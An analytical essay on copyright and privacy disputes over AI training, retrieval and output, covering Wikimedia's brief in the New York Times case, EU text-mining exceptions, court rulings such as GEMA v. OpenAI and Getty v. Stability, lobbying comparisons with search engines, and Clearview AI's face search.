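*Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, asked on 29 October 2026 to file a brief in the New York litigation in support of neither side. The foundation argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. It disagreed with the publishers in arguing that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" in copyright law.

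Wikimedia has interests on both sides. It builds machine-learning tools and wants to keep doing so. But Wikipedia's volunteers publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their text if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. A chatbot that reproduces an article without doing so does not comply with the licence. Wikipedia also depends on journalism and other published sources. In a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, the foundation warned that blanket fair use could lead to "a more closed web", with fewer sources available to its editors.

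Wikimedia's brief applies the search precedents more selectively than either party does. Courts allowed search engines to make complete copies but looked closely at what they displayed, and Wikimedia would likewise allow the initial copying but regulate the AI's answers. Its objection is strongest against answers that repeat a page's wording and weaker against short restatements of facts, which might not infringe copyright at all.

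Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Stein accepted 56 outside briefs, including one from Wikimedia, on 6 November 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had published excerpts from 20 filings that supported fair use. Rijo notes that OpenAI left out Wikimedia's, although the foundation agrees with the company about training.

### Duties that come with being a search engine

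A company that compares its product with a search engine may also have to accept a search engine's obligations. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate a search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large". The operator must then assess each year whether its service contributes to risks such as the spread of illegal content, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began examining whether to designate it.

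Since ChatGPT has that many users, the main question is whether it is a search engine. The Act's definition covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and that return results "in any format". A written answer with links seems to fit. How much of ChatGPT the duties should cover is less clear, because people also use it to write poems or computer code without searching. OpenAI could consistently argue that Browse should be treated like a search engine under copyright law but isn't one under the Act, since the two laws have different tests. But the Act regulates large search engines because they influence what millions of people read, and an AI answer arguably has more influence than a list of links.

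In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi for copying its search results. SerpApi sends automated queries to Google and sells the results to other businesses. Google accused it of disguising those queries as ordinary searches to get past SearchGuard, a system that blocks automated visitors. Google says this violates the US ban on circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, and that SerpApi resells pictures and data that Google licenses from others. SerpApi says it provides only information anyone can see in a browser without signing in.

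Google's complaint against SerpApi resembles the publishers' complaints about AI answers, because Google also made pages for people to read and objects to a company automatically copying them for its own product. Google says it differs from SerpApi because its crawler obeys website owners' instructions. This distinction is fair for ordinary search, but it does less to justify AI Overviews during the period when publishers could not refuse them without harming their position in search.

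Google accuses SerpApi of evading a barrier, so it can sue without conceding that crawling the web is unlawful. A publisher that relies on robots.txt has a weaker claim. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files, and compared the files to "keep off the grass" signs.

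## Text-mining exceptions applied to AI training in Europe

Under European Union law, copying a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless a specific exception applies, and there is no general defence like fair use. In 2019 EU legislators added two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data to find patterns. AI developers argue that training a model is a form of text and data mining. European legislators wrote the main conditions of acceptance into the law, whereas American judges have to work out from earlier rulings why courts accepted search technology.

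### Who may mine, and on what terms

The exceptions are Articles 3 and 4 of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the definition of mining on which both depend: any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including but not limited to "patterns, trends and correlations".

A medical researcher who wants to know whether a drug causes rashes might use a program that copies 50,000 journal articles and counts how often the drug's name and the word "rash" occur in the same paragraph. The program has to copy the articles to count the words, but the result is a number, which nobody would read in place of an article.

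Article 3 covers universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums that mine text and data for scientific research. They may keep their copies securely, for example to check results later, and publishers can't prohibit this by contract. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. What counts as research is less clear. *Mission without definition no more?*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, points out that EU legislation contains little formal definition of it.

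Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that mine for profit. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, and copyright owners may opt out.

Both articles require lawful access. Under the directive's preamble, this includes access through a subscription or an open licence, and to anything freely available online. A company may therefore mine a newspaper's articles under Article 4 if it subscribes and the newspaper has not opted out, but not if it bypasses the paywall.

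To opt out under Article 4, a rights holder must reserve the right to mine "expressly" and "in an appropriate manner", which for works online means in a machine-readable form. The preamble gives a website's terms and conditions as one example, which has caused trouble because lawyers write those terms for people to read.

The drafters wrote in the preamble that any harm to owners from Article 3 would be minimal and that member states should not provide compensation. They made no such prediction about Article 4, and gave owners the opt-out instead. They had commercial uses in mind, including business decisions and the development of new technologies, but they were writing before chatbots that could produce a passable news article were in wide use.

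### The copyright duty in the AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has required any company that puts a new general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover identifying and respecting opt-outs made under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The company must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

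Developers take this as confirmation that training is text and data mining. If Article 4 did not apply to training, a developer would need every owner's permission, whether or not the owner had opted out. The Act's preamble also mentions that developers may use mining techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse training content.

Opponents answer that a duty to obey copyright law does not change what that law permits. On their view, the duty would still have a purpose, because a developer may mine text while collecting and filtering it, before training begins. In a 2024 study for a German authors' group, the law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober argued that generative training falls outside the exception because it exploits authors' expression, not just the information in their works. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all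 unlicensed AI* (2025) likewise denies that the exceptions permit all AI development without licences.

The AI Act is good evidence that legislators in 2024 thought Article 4 applied to at least some of the copying involved in building a model. It does not establish that Article 4 covers every copy, and it cannot show what legislators intended in 2019. Verfassungsblog (2025) treats the training of a model, the model itself and its output as separate issues, and European courts have given different answers for different stages.

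### Kneschke v. LAION: assembling a dataset

LAION is a German non-profit association that publishes free datasets for training image models. Its largest, LAION-5B, contains the web addresses and captions of almost six billion pictures, but not the pictures themselves. To build it, LAION's software downloaded pictures, compared each with its caption and discarded the pairs that did not match.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under Germany's version of Article 3. It held that comparing pictures with captions is a search for correlations, and that creating a free dataset can be a step in scientific research even if companies later use it.

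The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs from accessing the site. The Regional Court did not have to decide whether this was a valid opt-out under Article 4, but it suggested that ordinary sentences might be machine-readable now that AI can understand them. The appeals court in Hamburg was stricter about what counts as machine-readable when it dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that Article 4 protected LAION as well, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021, when LAION made the copy, could interpret such a sentence and act on it. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

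LAION's copying was close to ordinary data mining. Its software assessed each picture, and LAION then kept a link to it, much as a search engine does. The ruling gives less support to a company that follows the links, downloads the pictures and trains a model on them, because it makes new copies for a different purpose. The Regional Court also declined to consider whether image generators trained on the dataset might compete with photographers, reasoning that nobody could have foreseen such effects when LAION made its copy.

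### GEMA v. OpenAI: lyrics retained in a model

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced much of the text in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright by retaining the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the text-mining exception covered neither act.

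OpenAI argued that its models store no specific texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court answered that EU law prohibits copying in any form. The lyrics counted as copied even though they existed only as numerical weights, because a simple request could produce them. They were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. On this reasoning, even a table of next-word probabilities could count as a copy of a sentence that it reliably reproduces.

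The court partly accepted the comparison with mining. It agreed that the exception can apply to language models and covers the copies a developer makes while preparing training text. But it reasoned that legislators had allowed mining because extracting information does not in itself interfere with an author's ability to sell the work. In the court's view, a model that retains the lyrics does interfere with that ability, so the exception does not cover retaining them.

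*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the case law, takes the opposite view, arguing that copying works to estimate probabilities fits the directive's definition of mining and that memorised passages are unintended errors. It would excuse those passages under the rule on incidental inclusion, which usually covers things like a poster in the background of a film scene. The Munich court rejected that defence too, because there was no larger work to which the lyrics were incidental. The defence also depends on the developer's intent, but the model gives a person who asks for a song the same text whether or not OpenAI meant it to learn the song.

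The ruling in GEMA v OpenAI is hard to comply with because a developer can't easily remove a text from a trained model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged this difficulty but still made developers responsible for preventing further infringement. They may need to filter outputs, buy licences or retrain later versions.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal will probably focus on whether memorisation counts as copying, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

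### Getty Images v. Stability AI: whether a model is a copy

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The photo agency Getty had sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on pictures listed by LAION. Britain is no longer in the EU, and its mining exception, which dates from 2014, covers only non-commercial research. The court did not have to apply that exception because Getty dropped its claim over training during the trial, having no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty also dropped its claim over the model's output after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

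Getty's remaining copyright argument relied on the English law against importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work. People in Britain could download Stable Diffusion, and Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that these weights were not a copy, because they had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

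The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had evidence that ChatGPT had produced the lyrics on request, whereas in London Getty did not claim that the weights stored its pictures. A court could consistently hold that a model is a copy of only the works it can reproduce. The experiments on memorisation also suggest that whether a model counts as a copy depends on the model and the work.

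The London case also shows how a developer can avoid a copyright claim by training abroad. The AI Act's drafters tried to prevent this by stating in the preamble that a company offering a model in the EU should respect European opt-outs wherever it trained the model.

### Like Company v. Google: the first case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had not ruled on generative AI by early December 2026, but its first case on the subject was close to a decision. In that case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini's use of articles from its websites. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that the company relied on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

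On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges on how to decide. His advice was independent and did not bind them. The judges had begun deliberating but had not set a date for judgment.

Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use". He still gave his opinion that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, but warned that he might refine some of his views on these questions in later cases.

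Szpunar attached the same two conditions to AI training that apply to other text mining. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the first bars developers from using obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or getting around technical barriers. This would rule out the LibGen downloads that Judge Chhabria excused in *Kadrey*. The second lets owners opt out through robots.txt or Google-Extended. They may also opt out through a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. A plain-language opt-out that failed against LAION's 2021 software might therefore succeed against a 2026 crawler.

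Szpunar applied a different test to Gemini's answers. The press right protects the way a publisher reports a story, but not the facts themselves. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an answer may infringe if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It may also infringe if it reuses the article's wording or presentation so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective precautions.

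Like Company's only example probably fails this test. Someone asked Gemini to summarise an article the company had published about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. An accurate two-sentence summary might also be lawful, even if it left readers with no reason to open the article, because it would replace the article by giving facts. The test therefore protects publishers from only some of the market substitution they complain about.

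### Whether training is close enough to mining

| Case | Collecting the data | Training and the finished model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kneschke v. LAION* (Hamburg) | Lawful, under both exceptions on appeal | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, under appeal) | The exception covers copies made to prepare the data | Lyrics retained in the model infringe | Lyrics in answers infringe |
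| *Getty v. Stability* (London) | Not decided | Training claim dropped; the weights are not a copy | Claim dropped |
| *Like Company v. Google* (Szpunar's opinion) | Article 4 generally applies | Article 4 generally permits training | May infringe, depending on access and wording |

The wording of the directive favours the developers. A language model's weights record how likely one word is to follow others, which is a kind of correlation. The directive's definition of mining covers any kind of information, whether or not a person can read the result.

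The purpose of the text-mining exception is harder to apply to AI training. A medical researcher's text-mining program produces a finding about the articles it analyzes. A model trained on the same articles might help someone make a similar finding, but it can also write a new article on the subject. Mining was easy to accept partly because its results rarely competed with the original works, but some of what a generative model produces can compete with them.

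This difference matters legally because of the three-step test, which limits every copyright exception in the EU. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Szpunar concluded that training can pass the test. But he also accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing income (Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). Against this, he observed that individual licences would be costly to negotiate and that copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such.

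Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion and found that 18 cited no source. Only one cited a measurement of traffic, prices or substitution, and Google disputes that figure. He grants that many of them may be true. Still, the American judges in the search cases had evidence about market effects, and a court that applies the three-step test to training would need similar evidence about how models affect sales of books, music and news.

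Some scholars worry more about a ruling that is too strict. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service. The Society, a group of academics, doubts that such an economy would solve the problems of consent and fair payment for authors. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise and points out that copyright still applies to what a model generates, but admits that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for its owners.

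The compromise depends on whether copyright owners can use the opt-out effectively. Robots.txt applies to a website, not a work, so a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites has to rely on those sites to opt out. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, which would make opting out simpler. But the signal does not stop a chatbot from retrieving the same page to answer a question. Szpunar thought publishers were in a strong position to bargain over that use because chatbots need their articles. Schrepel disagrees, because a publisher that blocks Google's crawler can also lose the readers who come from search.

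## The comparison in lobbying and government consultations

When a company compares its AI system with a search engine in court, an opponent can point out the differences, but officials running a public consultation receive the same comparison among thousands of written comments. The US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into AI in August 2023, before any American court had decided whether training a model is fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2023) reported that the office had received more than ten thousand comments by December, too many for the Alliance to review in the time allowed.

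### What developers told the Copyright Office

In its *Comments of a16z* (2023), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, cited rulings on three accepted technologies: image search, Google Books, and video game emulators, which let a computer run console games. It argued that in each case a company lawfully copied whole works to extract information and use it, and that developers do the same when they train a model.

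The firm included only one condition of acceptance, that the finished product should have "non-infringing outputs". It did not mention that search engines led people to the works they had copied, that Google restricted its snippets, or that the courts had looked for evidence of lost sales.

Other developers made different comparisons, and their opponents quoted many of these comparisons in replies that December. The table draws on quotations in the Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) and the replies of the Authors Guild (2023) and the Copyright Alliance.

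| Company | Accepted practice | Claimed likeness | Condition missing from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reverse engineering of software | Training takes works apart to model how language works | Engineers could not examine the code without copying it |
| Meta | A writer who learns by reading | Both find patterns across hundreds or thousands of books | Readers, schools or libraries usually pay for the books |
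| Anthropic | Earlier uses that courts found transformative | Copying is an intermediate step towards new outputs | Courts also considered what the finished product did |

Meta also argued that training is not a "consumptive" use, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. On this view, nobody enjoys a book when a program extracts statistics from it, so copyright might not apply.

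The Authors Guild accused the companies of "shifting their analogies to suit their purposes", because the companies compared training to human reading in one place and to mechanical analysis in another. A lawyer can use different comparisons for different points without contradiction, but these two conflict on whether training uses an author's expression. Young writers absorb rhythm and style from novels as well as facts, and that is much of why they read them. A company that compares its model to such a reader can't easily also claim that training extracts only facts about language.

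Google's submission has a similar problem. The Association of American Publishers noted that Google had told the Copyright Office that generative models are not information retrieval systems. That is accurate, and it helps Google explain why a model is not a store of copied books. But Google is also conceding that a model doesn't find works and send people to them, which is what made search acceptable.

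### What rights-holders compared training with

Rights-holders preferred comparisons with practices that the law already forbids or makes people pay for. OpenAI had told the Copyright Office that, in the early stage of training, a model is "not interested" in the expressive aspects of individual works, only in how words fit together. The Authors Guild compared this to saying that someone who plagiarises a piece of music is interested in the notes and their order but not in the melody. It also objected that developers had used pirated books, and that the massive scale of the lawbreaking did not excuse it. Music Business Worldwide's *Andreessen Horowitz's thoughts on AI* quotes Universal Music describing the "wholesale appropriation" of its catalogue.

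These comparisons also leave out differences. A plagiarist offers the copied melody to the public as new work, and a pirate site gives people books to read. A developer instead uses its copies to train a model, and most of what the model writes matches no particular book. The piracy comparison accurately describes how some developers obtained their books, but it does not apply to developers that bought their copies.

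The Copyright Alliance argued that a worthy final purpose does not excuse every copy made along the way. It borrowed an example from the *Texaco* ruling on photocopying: a newspaper can't fill its reporters' shelves with photocopied books on journalism and call this news reporting. Yet the Alliance also insisted that courts must judge training by its final purpose, the production of text and images that may compete with the originals. The two positions are consistent only if a final purpose can count against a copier but not in the copier's favour.

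The Alliance was more persuasive when it went through the developers' precedents one by one. It observed that the court in *Perfect 10* approved thumbnails because they pointed users to a source, a purpose generative AI does not have. It also discussed a 2009 ruling in favour of iParadigms, a company that stored school essays so that teachers could check new ones for plagiarism. The court found no harm to a market for the essays because selling them would encourage cheating, a concern that does not apply to novels or news.

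It overreached on HathiTrust by arguing that the case has little bearing on training, partly because no legislative history suggests that training is fair use. The HathiTrust court relied on a congressional report only when it approved access for people who could not read print, and it approved the search function without one.

The two sides also disagreed about licensing, which rights-holders presented as an accepted practice. The Association of American Publishers pointed to the digital royalty systems that already pay for music, literature and news. Andreessen Horowitz had argued in October that such a system could not work for AI. The Copyright Office already struggled to match royalties to owners under the Music Modernization Act, a 2018 law on streaming, although that system covers only about 25 million musical works. Training data contains billions of works, and nobody can identify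 the owners of many.

That is a serious objection to licensing everything, but the Authors Guild answered that developers need not do so, because whether training is fair use depends on the work. Training on a stranger's social media post might be fair even if training on a published novel is not. The rights to novels are also much easier to trace.

### The argument from money already spent

Andreessen Horowitz added an argument that does not depend on the comparison with search. It wrote that, over a decade or more, investors had put "billions and billions of dollars" into AI on the understanding that copyright law permits any copying needed to extract statistical facts. It said a different rule would upset "settled expectations", endanger future investment and help China. Under this reliance argument, the government should treat training as lawful because people spent money in the belief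 that it was.

The dates do not fit the claim well. A decade before October 2023, no appeals court had ruled on HathiTrust or Google Books. Investors could read the thumbnail cases, but those concerned small pictures that linked to larger ones. The Google Books ruling came in 2015, and the judges approved the service only as Google then ran it. An investor could reasonably predict from this that courts would accept training, and in 2025 two judges did find it highly transformative. But the question was still undecided when investors were making that prediction, so it was not a settled expectation. The Association of American Publishers said that developers had "gambled on a flawed assumption", and they did gamble, whether or not the assumption was flawed.

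A company's spending is also poor evidence of which rules it expected. Suppose a company expects a model to earn $10 billion if training needs no licences and $6 billion if it needs them. Building the model for $3 billion is profitable either way, so the company would build it whichever rule it expected.

Rights-holders have expectations too, since publishers pay advances and newspapers pay reporters on the understanding that others need permission to copy the resulting work. If reliance counts, a court would have to weigh each side's reliance against the other's and use the comparison with search to decide which was more reasonable. A rule that favoured past investment would also reward whichever company copied the most before anyone could stop it.

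American courts have sometimes protected investment in a copied work. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy part of the Java programming system for its Android phones, so that programmers who had learned Java could use their skills on a new platform. But the Court was protecting the effort programmers had put into learning Java, not the money Google had spent copying it. The closest equivalent in AI is the people and businesses who now depend on the models. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts their number at more than a billion a week.

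Users' dependence on a model matters mostly to the choice of remedy. A court that found training unlawful could order the developer to pay without making it withdraw the model. That would protect users while the developer still paid for the risk it took. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the cost of actual or potential liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of models. Anthropic has since agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books and continued to develop Claude. A start-up might not survive a similar bill, so Andreessen Horowitz's point about small companies is stronger than its point about the industry.

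### OpenAI's letter to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. TechSpot reported that OpenAI hoped the plan would help settle the copyright question in its favour, and argued that America needed this to stay ahead of China. Under the heading "Promoting the Freedom to Learn", the company compared training with learning rather than with search. It wrote that its models "learn from the works" and create something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". *Availability of inputs* (Sloan, 2025) quotes the passage and draws attention to the proviso about commercial value.

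The most important condition of acceptance is that the new use should take little of the original's market. OpenAI's letter presented this condition as already met, and no rights-holder could cross-examine the company about it. When OpenAI asked Judge Stein for a ruling in September 2026, it cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not substitute for the *Times*'s journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The *Times* could dispute those studies in court.

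### The British consultation

From December 2024 to February 2025, Britain's government consulted the public on four options. It could leave copyright law as it was, require a licence for all AI training, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception that let owners opt out and made developers more open about their sources. The government said at the outset that it preferred the exception with an opt-out, which closely resembles Article 4 of the EU's directive. The accepted practice behind this option was non-commercial text mining, which was already lawful in Britain.

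More than 11,500 people and organisations responded. Of those who used the online questionnaire, 88% wanted licences in all cases, 7% wanted no change, 3% chose the government's preferred option, and 0.5% chose the broad exception. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option.

The percentages describe people who chose to reply, many of them creators whose organisations had campaigned on the issue, so they don't measure British public opinion. They also don't show how much the replies mattered, since ministers were under pressure from both sides and the House of Lords had spent much of early 2025 trying to add protections for copyright owners to a data bill.

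### The Justice Department's filing

The U.S. administration sided with the developers. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the New York litigation. The department said that the United States wants to keep its lead in AI, and argued that a rule against training would threaten national security and help foreign rivals. It added that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies and "legacy media outlets". It took no position on whether licensing is feasible, but said that compulsory licensing would at least hamper innovation.

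One of the department's three comparisons was with Google Books. It cited the case as a model for examining each use separately, because the court had considered search, snippets and the libraries' own downloads in turn. The department likewise treated training as one use and a model's output as another. It therefore discussed Google's limits on snippets only as a matter for a later dispute about output.

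It compared training with the copying in *Google v. Oracle* because both helped people to create new things. The comparison leaves out how unusual the copied material was. Novels and news reports are much closer to the core of copyright than the copied part of Java, which the Court considered further from that core than most computer programs because its value came largely from programmers having learned to use it.

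The third comparison is with the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department argued that if a developer had to pay because its model's output competes with the books it learned from, Didion would have owed Hemingway damages whenever she published.

This comparison is better than the usual one with a reader, because Didion made copies. But her practice is accepted because she was one person with a typewriter and no publisher would have sued her, and those reasons don't apply to AI training. The argument also misdescribes Judge Chhabria's theory in *Kadrey*, which depends on a flood of competing works that a single novelist can't produce.

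In the filing, the Justice Department also disagreed with another part of the federal government, the Copyright Office. In May 2025, the month before Chhabria ruled, the Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory of market harm in a report that Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* describes as the culmination of the inquiry begun in 2023. The department called the report's reasoning "threadbare" and said that the court owed it no deference. The court owes the department no deference either, because a statement of interest is not a source of law, as Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* points out.

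### The public campaign

The EFF had made the case for the search comparison to a general audience in January 2026, during an annual campaign called Copyright Week. At the end of its article, it argued that search did not destroy creativity, and neither did the photocopier or the video recorder. The EFF accepts that workers have real reasons to fear automation, but thinks governments should help them without expanding copyright, because wider copyright would also burden researchers who mine scientific papers.

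The concern for researchers is well founded, but the article simplifies the legal history. Texaco lost its case over photocopied journal articles. The Supreme Court allowed people to record television at home, but the U.S. Department of Justice notes that the Court said resale or public display might be different. Photocopiers and video recorders remained in use because courts permitted some uses of them and not others. That history supports asking which uses of AI are fair more than giving general permission to train it.

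OpenAI began its own campaign on 30 October 2026 with a post called "Fair use benefits everyone". It published excerpts from 20 court filings and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo's list of the filers includes librarians, law professors, computer scientists, a comedian, two former members of Congress and the Justice Department. The organisations that filed included EFF, the American Council of the Blind and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, called training "among the most clearly transformative uses" that any court had considered.

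OpenAI said it was quoting from "some" of the filings and that the rest were on the public docket, but it did not give the total or quote anyone on the other side. Judge Stein accepted 56 outside briefs a week later. According to Hendrix, those supporting the plaintiffs came from groups including PEN America, ProPublica, the Writers Guilds and the main record-industry association, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the film-maker Ken Burns joined two of them. Writers, musicians and economists were each divided, but someone who read only OpenAI's post might conclude that they agreed with the company.

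The post also made intermediate positions harder to see. It left out Wikimedia's brief and included one from Sag, whom Hendrix counts among those supporting neither party. A professor can think training is usually fair without wanting OpenAI to win every claim, but an excerpt about fair use does not convey that distinction.

OpenAI's longer page about the lawsuit is similarly selective. It lists *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as confirmation that fair use protects training, without mentioning Chhabria's view that training would be unlawful in many circumstances. The 2026 entries omit the appeals court's ruling against ROSS, but include OpenAI's discovery that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded one of the key studies they cited without disclosing it. The plaintiffs withdrew the study in October.

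### Whether the comparison changed any decision

Filings and consultation responses are good evidence of who made a comparison, when, and to whom, but much weaker evidence of its influence. EFF, for example, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that much of what a model learns is unprotected fact, such as that limes are green and cats have four legs. It made its case to the public in January 2026 and supported OpenAI before Judge Stein that autumn.

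It is hard to tell whether lobbying influenced the American government's position. OpenAI asked for support on fair use in March 2025, and a year later the White House stated in its legislative recommendations that training does not violate copyright law. The Justice Department repeated this in September. Lobbying could explain this sequence, but President Trump had already made American dominance in AI a national policy in January 2025, and an administration with that aim might have reached the same view unprompted. Showing influence would require evidence from inside the government, such as drafts, emails or the testimony of officials.

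The comparison has sometimes failed to persuade. Many of the largest developers made it to the Copyright Office, which accepted that the search rulings were relevant but rejected the claim that training is merely analysis. In September 2026 ROSS drew the Third Circuit's attention to the Justice Department's statement. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports Thomson Reuters' reply that the statement did not support ROSS's defence. The court ruled against ROSS before the end of the month. That ruling is a poor guide to how Judge Stein will treat the same statement, because the department was defending the training of large language models, whereas ROSS had built a search engine for lawyers.

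## Clearview AI: face recognition presented as a search engine

Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to police forces, has told regulators and courts that its product is a search engine. The people who object to it are mostly those who appear in the pictures it copied. Unlike the objectors in the copyright disputes, they often own no rights in the copied material, so they rely on privacy law.

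### From a photograph to a list of links

The system works in four steps, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). A crawler searches public web pages for pictures of faces and copies them, along with each page's title and address. A neural network then converts each face into a template, a list of 512 numbers. When a customer uploads a picture, the network makes a template of that face, and the software compares it with every template in the database. The customer receives thumbnails of the matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from.

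Developers train such networks to produce similar numbers for two pictures of the same person. Suppose a template had only three numbers, and the template for the uploaded face was (0.6, 0.8, 0). One common way to compare two templates is to multiply their corresponding numbers and add the results, so that a perfect match scores 1. A stored picture with the template (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.96, and one with (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.9, the software returns only the first picture.

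Clearview had about three billion pictures in 2021. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on face search, Vlačihová now puts the figure at 60 billion faces, many of which must belong to the same people. At that scale, even a system that wrongly matched only one in every billion pairs of faces would return about 60 pictures of somebody else in each search.

Clearview at first gave free trials to private companies as well as police. In Canada, users opened 48 accounts and ran thousands of searches, but only the RCMP, the national police force, paid. The company said in 2020 it had cancelled all its contracts with private customers. Its government customers include ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, as Cushing and Masnick report on Techdirt.

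### Clearview's comparison with Google

Clearview asked the Canadian regulators why they were "treating them differently from other search engines". It also said that a Clearview search of someone's picture does about as much harm as a Google search of the person's name.

| Step | Web search | Clearview |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | A crawler copies public pages | A crawler copies pictures of faces from public pages |
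| Analysing | The software records which words occur on which pages | The software computes a biometric template of each face |
| Query | Words the searcher already knows, such as a name | A picture of a face, including a stranger's |
| Result | Links to pages | Thumbnails and links to pages that show the same person |
| If the page disappears | The engine normally drops it after a later crawl | Clearview keeps the picture and the template |

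The resemblance to a search engine is closer here than in most of the copyright cases. Clearview links every result to its source, shows only thumbnails, and told the regulators that its crawler obeys robots.txt. It also seems unlikely to reduce a photographer's sales. It therefore comes close to meeting all four conditions under which search was accepted. But those conditions protect whoever owns a picture or runs a website. A wedding guest whose face appears on the photographer's site has no control over its robots.txt file and no sales to protect.

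Clearview's comparison with a name search uses the wrong baseline, because someone has to know a name before searching for it, and Clearview's product supplies the name. A person who photographs a stranger at a demonstration can't type the stranger's name into Google, but could upload the picture to Clearview and probably find a page that gives the name.

### Whether a public picture is free to use

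In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia jointly found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent, and argued that it didn't need to because the pictures were publicly available. iNFOnews' *Alberta's personal information protection law ruled partly unconstitutional* reports that in a later case Clearview cited rulings that people can't reasonably expect privacy in what they knowingly expose to the public.

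This argument has some appeal, since anyone may look at a public photograph and remember the face. But it assumes that the person in the picture chose to publish it, although friends, employers and strangers post many of the pictures. It also treats permission to look as permission for every other use. A further difficulty is that nobody published the face template, which Clearview made from the picture.

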